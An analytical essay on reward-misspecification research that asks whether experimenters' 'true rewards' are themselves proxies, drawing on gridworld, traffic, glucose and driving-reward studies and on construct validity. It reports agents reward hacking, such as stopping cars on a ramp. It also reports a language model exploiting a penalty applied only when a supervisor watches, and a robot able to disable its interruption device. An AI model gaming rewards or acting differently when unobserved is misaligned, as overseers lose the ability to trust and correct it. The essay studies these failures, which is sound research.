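# Whether the "True Reward" in Reward-Misspecification Experiments Is Itself a Proxy

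## What an experiment with a known true reward is

In a reward-misspecification experiment, AI safety researchers train an agent to score well on a measure they know to be flawed, then evaluate it with a second measure not used in training. The literature calls this second measure the "true" reward. It represents what the researchers want from the agent, and they use the gap between the two scores to judge how far the flaw has moved the agent's behavior away from that goal.

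The experiments use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about, such as three points for passing a checkpoint or minus one for every second that a driver sits in a queue. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The return of a policy π under a reward function R, written J(π, R), is the total reward it earns on average. It is the expected sum of R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in situation s, over all the steps of a run. (Many authors also shrink the rewards of later steps by a fixed factor.) The experiments rely on the fact that R need not be the reward function π was trained on, so a policy trained on one reward function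 can be evaluated under another.

Designers rarely have a rule that expresses exactly what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system. Its owners may care about users' well-being, but that is hard to measure, so engineers reward clicks or watch time. A proxy reward (P) is a reward like this, which the agent trains on and which stands in for some target. The true reward, or gold standard (G), is what the experimenters use to score the agent. What matters (W) is whatever the true reward is meant to capture, whether that is the designer's intent or the interests of the people affected. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the true reward.

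Experimenters write a second reward because one is seldom available in real applications. Pan and colleagues point out that in applications such as traffic control or the response to an epidemic, the true reward may be observed "only sporadically or not at all". The engineer who trains on watch time can see it rise but has no matching curve for well-being. If well-being falls, people may find out from complaints or from a survey years later, but nobody can say when in training the fall began or whether a larger model would have made it worse. In a simulator, experimenters can also write a rule for the target, compute both rewards for every policy, and plot them together. An environment that comes with both rewards is a paired-reward testbed.

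### The hidden performance function

An early and much-used collection of such testbeds is *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017). In each environment, an agent moves one square at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent receives an ordinary reward function, R, but not the performance function, R*. Leike, Martic and colleagues describe R* as a second reward function that captures "what we actually want the agent to do".

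In one of these worlds, a boat should sail laps around a track, but it can collect just as much reward by moving back and forth over a single marked square. The performance function counts net progress around the track, so the boat scores nothing for moving back and forth.

Leike and colleagues used the two rules to sort safety problems. They call a problem a specification problem if R and R* differ. The agent can then do its assigned task perfectly and still fail, because the task was the wrong one. If R and R* are identical, they call it a robustness problem, and the difficulty has another source, as in a world where the safe path across a lava lake shifts by a square between training and testing.

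They then trained two standard learning algorithms on all the environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both scored poorly on the hidden functions of the specification problems. The researchers were not surprised, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for coping with a reward that omits part of the goal. They concede that the test can look unfair, because it scores agents on something they cannot see, but argue that safety-critical applications are likely to put agents in the same position.

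"AI Safety Gridworlds" notes that each performance function is tailored to its own environment and may not carry over to another instance of the same problem. It adds that in real cases R* would exist only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that neither the designer nor the agent could access it. A gridworld has an explicit R* because it is small enough for someone to write one down.

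### Nine proxies in four simulators

The gridworlds show that the two rewards can diverge. Pan and colleagues studied how the gap changes as agents become more capable, using more realistic settings. They took four existing environments: a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among simulated human drivers; a model of COVID-19 spreading through a population based on Austin, Texas; a simulator of blood glucose in a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired true rewards with nine flawed proxies and sorted the flaws into three types.

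A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A true reward for traffic might include commute time and acceleration (hard acceleration burns fuel), while the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to measure the same concept, as congestion can be measured by commute time or by average speed. A misspecification of scope measures too narrow a domain, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

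For every pair, the experimenters train an agent on the proxy alone and then score it on the true reward. They repeat this with neural networks whose parameter counts span two to four orders of magnitude, and track how both scores change as the networks grow.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | misweighting | no | no |
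| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | misweighting | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average velocity replaces commute time | ontological | yes | yes |
| Traffic | monitors velocity only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | penalises health costs too little | misweighting | no | no |
| COVID-19 | leaves out political cost | ontological | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives too little weight to smooth movement | misweighting | no | no |
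| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | ontological | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk replaces cost of treatment | ontological | yes | no |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly. Only one of the four misweighted proxies lowered it, compared with three of the four ontological ones, but nine cases are far too few to establish a general rule.

The table also mostly reflects one way of making an agent more capable, which is to use a bigger network. Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, finer control over actions, and better observations as checks. In the table, "harmless" means harmless over the range of model sizes they tried. The Riverraid proxy that undercounts smooth movement appears as harmless, but when they trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then declined.

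The authors call the abrupt cases phase transitions, borrowing the physics term for changes such as water freezing at a particular temperature. They mean a threshold of capability at which the agent's behaviour changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. The term describes what they saw in the plots and in the agents' behaviour, and has no mathematical theory behind it. They worry about these thresholds because extrapolating the trend from small agents to large ones would not have predicted them.

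### The blocked ramp

In the best-known of the nine cases, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars have simulated human drivers, who go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls the acceleration of the automated cars and observes only the position and speed of those cars and their immediate neighbours. The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter. The proxy replaces commute time with average velocity, which at first seems equivalent because both measures seem to reward flowing traffic.

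Smaller models merged their cars onto the highway as intended, and the vehicles already there slowed down a little to let them in. Larger models earned a higher proxy reward by stopping their cars on the ramp. The highway vehicles, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake, so average velocity rose. Average commute time got much worse because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

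As an invented example, suppose twenty cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is waiting on the ramp. If it merges, all twenty-one travel at 22 metres per second, and each needs about 45 seconds. If it stays put, the other twenty travel at 25 metres per second and need 40 seconds each, while the stopped car is still there when the simulation ends after 300 seconds. Keeping the car on the ramp raises the average velocity from 22 to 23.8 metres per second. It also raises the average commute from 45 seconds to 52, because the stopped car loses more than four minutes while the others save only about five seconds each.

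Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that average speed is a sensible proxy for commute time. They say designers picture a range of ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that tracks the goal within it. When cars drive as people normally do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, and Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed this correlation in the same traffic simulator, using a standard model of human driving. The correlation broke down once they trained a policy to maximise speed. Pan and colleagues had also measured correlations, but on policies from their own training runs. Most of their proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including proxies that agents went on to hack. The one negative case was the highway merge with velocity in place of commute time. The two findings are compatible because the correlation between two rewards depends on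 whose behaviour is measured, and the data on human drivers doesn't include cars that block the ramp.

Studies also differ in what they compare the true reward with when they call it "lower". Pan and colleagues compare larger agents with smaller ones. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the trained policy with the ordinary behaviour they started from, and count it as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below that baseline. A policy could pass one test and fail the other, but both tests judge it by the true reward.

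The same goes for the detection task that Pan and colleagues built from their experiments, in which a monitor has to pick out misbehaving policies. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. A monitor does well if its output matches labels that came from G.

### The same environments in 2026

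Researchers still use both designs. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text so that language models could play them, and kept the hidden reward separate from the one the agent collects. In a gridworld that deducts points for stepping on a certain square only when a supervisor is present, GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points of observed reward and 13 of hidden reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators to test a method that infers a reward function from preferences. To check whether the method could recover a known reward, they took two different "ground-truth" rewards for each simulator from earlier work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt.

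One of their two ground truths for traffic is to maximise mean velocity, and the other trades mean velocity off against safe distances between cars. Mean velocity is the quantity that the larger models had exploited by parking on the ramp. Any target can be used to test whether a method recovers it, but this choice means that mean velocity has served as the flawed proxy in one experiment and as the ground truth in another, on the same stretch of simulated road.

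In the invented example above, commute time ranked the two outcomes the way most people would, but that ranking depends on the number of cars. If the highway had sixty cars instead of twenty and nothing else changed, the average commute would be about 44 seconds with the ramp blocked and about 45 with the merge. The true reward would then be higher with the ramp blocked, even though the driver on the ramp would be as stuck as before. Somebody chose to average over all the cars, just as somebody chose to measure speed. If people wrote both rewards, what makes one of them true?

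## What "true" means, and the argument that the true reward is a proxy

Researchers use the phrase "true reward" in at least four senses, and a reward can be true in one sense but not in another.

In the simplest sense of "true", a reward is true within an experiment just because the experimenters declare it to be. Leike and colleagues use this sense when they call the performance function of a gridworld "by definition desirable".

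Other authors use "true" to mean what the designer intends. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) posits a true reward function that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and assumes the agent only ever receives an approximation of it. A written rule is then true if it ranks outcomes as the designer would.

"True" can also refer to the interests of the people affected, such as passengers, patients or users. These interests can differ from the designer's intent. For example, the owner of a recommender system may want watch time for its own sake.

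Lastly, some experimenters treat the output of a trusted measuring procedure as the truth. The procedure might be a panel of human raters, a suite of software tests or a large model that scores text. In this sense, a reward is true if the procedure returned it, even though the procedure can be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that grade text, defines measurement error as the difference between a score and the concept it is meant to measure.

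In the invented highway example, sixty cars are on the road and one is waiting on the ramp. Over a 300-second simulation, the average commute is slightly shorter if the waiting car never merges. If the experimenters have declared average commute time to be the true reward, then blocking the ramp is the better outcome by stipulation. The designer probably didn't intend this, because an engineer who sets out to shorten commutes doesn't want to strand a commuter. Whether it serves the drivers' interests depends on how one weighs about five seconds saved for each of sixty people against one person never getting home. The ranking also depends on the length of the run, which has nothing to do with commuting. The stopped car's commute is recorded as 300 seconds only because the simulation ends then. If it ran for 400 seconds, the average with the ramp blocked would rise to about 46 seconds, against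 45 with the merge, and merging would become the better outcome by the same measure.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling the true reward a proxy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People write a testbed's true reward, as a finite specification.
2. Such specifications omit or misweigh some of what matters.
3. Whatever omits or misweighs its target is a proxy for that target.
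4. So the true reward is a proxy for what matters.

In the conclusion, "proxy" means only that the true reward stands in for a target. The agent trains on the proxy reward P, not on the true reward.

Premise 1 holds for the gridworlds and for the traffic, pandemic, glucose and Riverraid simulators, where the true reward is a short piece of code. It doesn't hold as worded for a gold reward model, because nobody writes the numbers inside a trained network, although people choose the training examples, the raters and the training method. If a panel of people judges every run afresh, there is no finite rule, but somebody still picked the panel and wrote its instructions. Changing "write" to "write, train or commission" makes the premise cover both cases.

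A specification can be finite and still complete. The definition of checkmate, for example, fits in a paragraph and omits nothing. A finite rule falls short only if its target contains more information than the rule can hold, and Marklund and colleagues make this precise with information theory. In their model, the designer sends the agent a message of k bits about the true reward r*, and the agent constructs a proxy r̂ from the message. They prove that k ≥ I(r*; r̂), where I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one function reveals about the other. If the designer sends 1,000 bits, the agent can't construct a proxy that contains 1,500 bits of information about what she wants. Whether 1,000 bits are enough depends on how complicated her wants are.

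Premise 2 says that human preferences are too complex to codify. Marklund and colleagues open their paper with this claim, but they assume it in their model and prove what follows from it, so support for the premise has to come from elsewhere.

Some of the evidence comes from experimenters' own admissions. In one gridworld, a robot must walk through a spot where a device sometimes halts it, and it should not go out of its way to disable the device. Leike and colleagues say in a footnote that their performance function for this world is an "imperfect approximation" of the published definition of the property they wanted to test. The approximation is easy to implement but can break if the robot knows in advance whether the device will halt it. The function was imperfect even though the grid was tiny and they controlled it completely. This is one case, and other true rewards need their own examination,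 but it would be odd if specifications became more faithful in larger worlds.

The need to choose weights is a more general reason to accept premise 2. When a reward combines several considerations, somebody has to decide how much each counts against the others, such as how many seconds of commuting one burst of hard acceleration is worth. The list of considerations can be complete and the weights still wrong, and if the people affected disagree, there may be no single right set of weights. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe concepts with several understandings, some of them conflicting, as essentially contested. They think any one measure is unlikely to fully capture such a concept.

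Premise 2 is therefore a well-supported generalisation about intentions and interests, but it has exceptions. For example, if all someone wants from a boat is that it complete laps, the number of laps fully expresses her intention.

Premise 3 depends on what "proxy" means. Jacobs and Wallach point out that nobody can measure a person's height without error. But if a ruler's errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings converges on the real height, and it would be strange to call the ruler a proxy. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging the reported heights doesn't remove this error.

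If anything that departs from its target counts as a proxy, the conclusion is true but trivial, since it applies even to rulers. The conclusion is alarming if a proxy is a measure that one can raise while lowering the target. But then premise 3 is false as it stands, because a reward can omit something harmlessly. Suppose a traffic reward ignores passengers' comfort, and comfort always improves when commutes get shorter. The omission would then never lead anyone to prefer the worse of two policies. To show that a true reward is a proxy in the alarming sense, a critic has to find behaviour that raises the reward while lowering the target.

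The two rewards also differ because the agent is trained on watch time and not on the true reward. A flaw in watch time is dangerous because training reinforces any behaviour that raises watch time, including behaviour that exploits the flaw. Training doesn't push the agent to exploit flaws in the true reward, so an equally large flaw there may never affect a result. This protection weakens when researchers use the true reward to select or tune their methods. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent "trained by peeking at the (ad hoc) performance function" would not be progress.

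### The closed-world reply

Defenders of testbeds have a good answer to premises 2 and 3. They can say that a toy world contains nothing for the stipulated reward to omit. Checkmate is what winning at chess consists of, not a proxy for it. Simulated traffic likewise consists only of numbers, with no tired commuters or burned fuel, so if the experimenters declare some arrangement of those numbers to be good, no further fact about that world could prove them wrong.

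This reply is sufficient for some results. Suppose an experiment finds that agents trained on quantity A, above a certain network size, earned more of A and less of quantity B. That finding concerns two functions and a learning algorithm, and it holds whatever B stands for. The same goes for the definition of a hackable pair. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) notes that its definition is symmetric, so swapping the two reward functions doesn't change its meaning, and that the distinction between "proxy" and "true" comes from the paper's motivation. Proving that reward hacking can happen at all requires only one stipulated pair of functions.

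The reply fails when researchers report a result as being about traffic, patients or human intent. A simple check is to replace every meaningful name in the claim with a letter and see whether the claim still asserts the same thing. "Larger models earned less of B" passes, but "larger models made commutes worse" fails because it relies on B tracking how long people take to get home. "This method keeps patients healthy" and "this agent violates its designer's intent" also fail.

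Even sorting proxies into types can depend on something outside the closed world. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt class average velocity as an ontological misspecification because it and commute time both measure congestion. But then congestion is distinct from both. Commute time is one of several measures of it, and the experimenters use "true" to label the one they preferred.

Even in chess, the score becomes a proxy when somebody uses it for another purpose. A teacher might count a pupil's wins to judge how well she understands the game. Even an accurate count is only a rough measure of her understanding, because she may have won by memorising opening traps.

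### A proxy for what?

A reward is a proxy only in relation to a target, so the same function can be the target of a second function and a proxy for a third. For example, mean velocity was a flawed proxy in one traffic experiment and the ground truth in another.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a longer chain with real consequences. Health-care providers in the United States use risk models to choose the patients who will benefit most from programmes that offer extra help with complex conditions. The models are built on the assumption that these are the patients with the greatest care needs. Many measure care needs by care costs, and predict a patient's future costs from past costs.

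The engineers who train such a model treat next year's actual bill as the ground truth and judge the model accurate if its predictions come close to it, but to a doctor the bill is a proxy for how ill the patient is. Jacobs and Wallach draw on Obermeyer and colleagues, who analyzed one such model and found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, although racial disparities in health might suggest the opposite pattern. Better predictions of cost would not have fixed this, because the problem was the quantity the engineers treated as true.

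Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced the term after a committee of the American Psychological Association had tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. For predictive validity, an investigator compares test scores with a criterion that she obtains later, and for concurrent validity, with one available at the same time, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. For content validity, she shows that the test items are a sample of the universe of items that interests her. Construct validity, the fourth type, is for attributes that nobody can observe directly, so she has no such criterion or universe of items to check the test against.

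In a paired-reward testbed, the true reward is the criterion. Experimenters compare the proxy with it as a psychologist compares a questionnaire with a diagnosis. The simulator has no further criterion for judging the true reward itself. Cronbach and Meehl addressed the same difficulty with a nomological network, which Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, glosses as a "lawful network". Researchers state how the attribute they want to measure should relate to other attributes and to things they can observe, then check whether the scores fit those relationships.

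Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, several of which translate directly into questions about a true reward. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts relevant facts that were not used to construct it. For a traffic reward, one could check whether the reward predicts how many drivers complain about a junction.

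Convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same concept, is the easiest aspect to test and the easiest to misread. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures that nobody has properly validated gives "a false sense of security". COMPAS scores would probably correlate with any other score built on arrests, but that correlation would not show whether they track crimes that led to no arrest. Experimenters who compared two rewards from one traffic simulator would run the same risk. If the simulator has no pedestrians, both rewards leave them out, so agreement between the rewards is no evidence that pedestrians are safe.

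Jacobs and Wallach also argue that validity is always a matter of degree. Asking how valid a true reward is frames the dispute better than asking whether it is a proxy, because almost every true reward stands in for something. It may measure that thing well enough to support one claim but far too badly to support another. However, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in the practice of evaluating AI. The idea came from psychology, but Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

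### Whether the regress ends

If the true reward is a proxy for what matters, an experimenter might write a fuller reward that includes what the first one omits. That reward would also be a finite specification, so the same argument would apply to it. This regress could end in a fact about what the designer intends or in people's considered judgement, or it could never end.

Many researchers take the first option for granted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), for instance, assumes a true reward "which the designer knows implicitly". Leike and colleagues agree that the true reward is only implicit outside a testbed, but hold that even the designer can't access it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a person can recognise a bad outcome on sight without being able to list all bad outcomes beforehand. But if designers can't directly access their own true reward, somebody has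 to infer it from what they do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone reveals little about what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly still has to work out which p and R, with p(R) = π, produced it.

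Their first theorem says that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. So if a man always gets home late, his driving is consistent both with wanting to be early and planning badly, and with wanting to be late and planning well.

When too many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find that this doesn't help. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd, such as one in which the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. Every sensible pair also has an opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and is reliably bad at getting it. If the reversed planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R),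 then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the opposite pair produces exactly the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer.

The result about simplicity assumes a computer language in which operations like this reversal take little code. The authors also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, and they give qualitative arguments for this. The problem of the opposite pair doesn't depend on that conjecture.

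They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think four tens are improbable. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but her call is consistent with both. An observer might work out which reward Alice has by examining the steps of her reasoning, but would first have to know what each step refers to.

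Writing down a reward function is also a behaviour. When an experimenter declares commute time to be the true reward, her choice is evidence of what she wants, but how we should interpret it depends on how well she expresses what she wants as a formula.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another's wants all the time and often agree, so they don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. They infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how others are likely to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that observation alone can't supply them. The designer's intent can therefore end the regress only if we make such an assumption. Almost everyone would grant it for the blocked ramp, since hardly anyone thinks a traffic engineer wants to strand drivers. There is much less shared opinion about how to trade off seconds against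 fuel.

One could instead stop at what people would endorse after reflection. In a well-known version of this idea, the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann mention reflective equilibrium only in passing, among several proposals they call "underdefined and disputed", but they collect evidence that people's judgements vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People assessed their own values differently when researchers changed the order of the questions. Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about which answer to a puzzle was rational, and some of the participants changed their minds.

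Only some of these findings count against reflection. The order of the questions shouldn't affect a considered judgement, so an order effect suggests the judgements weren't very considered. But changing one's mind after hearing an argument is what reflection is for. It still leaves a practical problem, because a reward function that matched a person's judgement before the argument will not match it afterwards.

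The regress may also never end, but that need not be a serious problem. Measurements of children's height are never perfect, yet doctors can tell which children are growing because the errors are small compared with the growth. Similarly, a true reward that is wrong about details can still be used to detect a large failure. It is much less useful for ranking two policies when the difference between them is about as large as the reward's likely error.

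### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the gap between a written reward and the intended one as an inference problem. It proposes that a robot should take the reward function it receives as an observation about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it, and should account for the environment the designer had in mind.

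Their robot moves around a grid of different terrains. The designer writes a set of weights w̃, one for each feature of the terrain, while the weights she really wants are w*. The robot assumes that she chose w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here ξ is a path that the robot would take in the training environment if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) records the features of that path. E[w* · φ(ξ)] is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The formula means that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they have thought about. The robot reverses the formula with Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence, to assign a probability to each candidate for w*.

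An invented example shows what this achieves. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the designer never thought about lava. The robot considers two candidates for the true reward. In one, lava carries no extra penalty, and in the other, each square of lava subtracts another 10 points. The training maps contain no lava, so both candidates give every training path the same score. The written reward therefore gives no evidence for either, and if the robot starts with even odds, it keeps them. On a new map, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes ten steps and avoids it. A robot that reads its reward literally goes straight, because −4 is better than −10. A robot that averages over the two candidates also goes straight, because the average of −4 and −14 is −9. Only a robot that plans for the worst candidate compares −14 with −10 and takes the detour.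 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning because planning on the average would discard the uncertainty the robot has just inferred.

The formula also contains a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Reversing the signs of both β and w* leaves the exponent unchanged, so a designer who wants the opposite of w*, and who reliably writes rewards that defeat her own wishes, would have been just as likely to write the same w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude her by assuming that designers are roughly competent in the settings they have considered. This is a sensible normative assumption, but the robot doesn't learn it from the data.

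To test their method for recovering a designer's intentions, the authors needed a true reward, so they wrote one themselves. Under this reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer, "Alice", is fictional, and no human designer took part. In the simpler trials the authors drew Alice's written rewards at random, and in the harder ones they chose +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They list studies with human subjects as future work.

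Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored their method even more narrowly, by the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. On this measure, it did better than taking the written reward literally. The measure suits the claim that the method keeps a robot out of terrain its designer forgot. But it omits the other two parts of the true reward, so a robot that never left its starting square would have earned a perfect score. They acknowledge a related weakness in worst-case planning, since it steers the robot away from unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Their example is a giant pot of gold, which a robot could have walked past without worsening its score.

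## Hand-written true rewards checked one by one

If validity is a matter of degree, each true reward has to be examined separately. For each one, we need to ask what it leaves out, how much weight it gives each thing it counts relative to the others, and what an agent would do if trained on it directly. The last question is useful even though testbeds exist to train agents on something else. Training searches for whatever earns the highest total, so it shows which behaviour a reward ranks first, and people can then judge whether they would want that behaviour.

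### The price of a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned the question about exchange rates into a calculation. They imagine three trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In another, it never leaves its parking space. In the third, it arrives. Hardly anyone would dispute that the crash is the worst of these and the arrival the best. If a reward function G ranks them in that order, there is some probability p of arriving at which a gamble between arriving and crashing is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

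G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

This p is the reward's indifference point, the highest risk of a crash at which the chance of completing the trip is still worth taking under that reward. People can compare it with the risk they would accept themselves.

One of their examples is a reward from 2018 for crossing a road junction. The agent loses 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so arriving earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Crashing halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A parked car runs out the 20-second limit and earns −1. The indifference point is then

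p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.8349.

A policy that crashes on 16% of its attempts, or about once for every five safe crossings, still scores better than one that never sets off. Each crossing is only some 20 metres long, so that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

The time limit affects this result as much as the crash penalty does. For junctions where something blocks the driver's view, the same researchers allowed 60 seconds. With everything else unchanged, the parked car loses 3 points, p falls to 0.65, and the reward favours setting off even with a 34% chance of a crash. Nobody would choose to accept twice the risk at a blind junction. This higher tolerance for risk comes from a time limit that the researchers probably set just to keep the runs short, much as the length of the simulation determined whether blocking the ramp was good for commuters.

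Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten allowed the calculation. In seven of the nine, the trip that ends in a crash earned more than staying parked, so there was no indifference point to find. (One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, which they exempt from real-world standards of safety.) These are four of the nine:

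| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Kilometres per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |
| Navigating a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none: the crash outranks parking |
| Urban driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none: the crash outranks parking |

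(For the crowd, the paper prints −515.71 as the value of the crash, but the reward as stated gives about −2,342, and only that figure yields the paper's own indifference point.)

To compare the rewards with human judgement, Knox and colleagues estimated how far various American drivers travel between police-recorded collisions. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, the one for driving through a crowd, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager would be acceptable.

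The CARLA reward implies an odd exchange rate between progress and damage. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the agent earns one point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points if the car suffers total damage. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The agent is deterred from crashing because a crash ends the run, so it forfeits the points for the remaining distance. Among policies that drive, the reward still ranks arriving far above crashing, so the flaw appears only when the options include not driving at all.

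A practical argument for lenient penalties is that if the collision penalty is too high, an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that this argument concerns how to train the agent, not what the task is. A designer could define a true reward with an acceptable tolerance for risk, then gradually raise the collision penalty towards that reward's level during training.

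Most of these rewards were also training rewards, and their designers often judged the finished policies by some other measure. The survey therefore doesn't show that the second reward in a paired-reward testbed is equally bad. But the calculation works for any rule that adds up points, including one used only for scoring.

Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of consequence that a driving reward might need to include, among them fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Measures that regulators and companies use, such as miles per collision, cover two of the eight. A reward can also include the right quantity and still not match people's preferences. If it gives credit for the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues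 say they would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### Two candidates for the true glucose reward

The agent in Pan and colleagues' blood glucose simulator decides every five minutes how much insulin to give the patient. The researchers train it on a measure of medical risk, which reflects how likely the patient is to suffer an acute episode of low blood sugar. They then score it on the expected cost of hospital visits and insulin, putting the average emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32.

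Under the true reward, one emergency visit therefore counts the same as about 4,219 units of insulin ($1,350 / $0.32). For a patient who uses 50 units a day (an invented figure), that is twelve weeks' supply. A safer plan that needed five extra units a day would cost $584 more per year, and the true reward would rank it higher only if it prevented at least one visit every 2.3 years.

Pan and colleagues found that larger models reduced the medical risk more than smaller ones did, but gave more insulin and cost more overall. The true reward fell in this environment because of the higher cost, even though the patient was safer. By the arithmetic above, the larger models must have used more than 4,219 extra units of insulin for every visit they prevented.

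Cost has a serious claim to be the truer reward. Pan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that a patient with little money may prefer the cheapest plan to the least risky one, and they cite research on patients who use too little insulin because of its price. If a patient can't pay for a plan, she may not follow it, and then the low risk that the simulator computed doesn't apply to her. The cost measure also reflects health, because it includes hospital visits.

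But an emergency bill is a poor measure of the harm, because it omits fear, injury, the chance of death and any episode that doesn't end in hospital. Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for rewards in general: express everything in money, including things that have no price. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each severe episode carried a one in 10,000 chance of death (again an invented figure), this would add $1,160 to the cost of a visit and raise the exchange rate to about 7,844 units of insulin. A larger model that used 6,000 extra units per prevented visit would be misaligned at the original rate but an improvement at the higher one.

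A change in the price of insulin could also reverse the verdict. For the same model, the two sides balance at 22.5 cents a unit, so if the price dropped from 32 cents to 20, the experimenters would have to reclassify the model as well behaved, even though it gave the same doses to the same simulated patient.

Training an agent directly on cost would probably reveal a worse problem. Dangerously low blood sugar in these patients usually comes from too much insulin, but too little is also dangerous because it lets blood sugar climb. The $1,350 is the price of a visit for low blood sugar. If the reward counts only those visits, the cheapest policy is to give no insulin at all, and the patient would soon be gravely ill.

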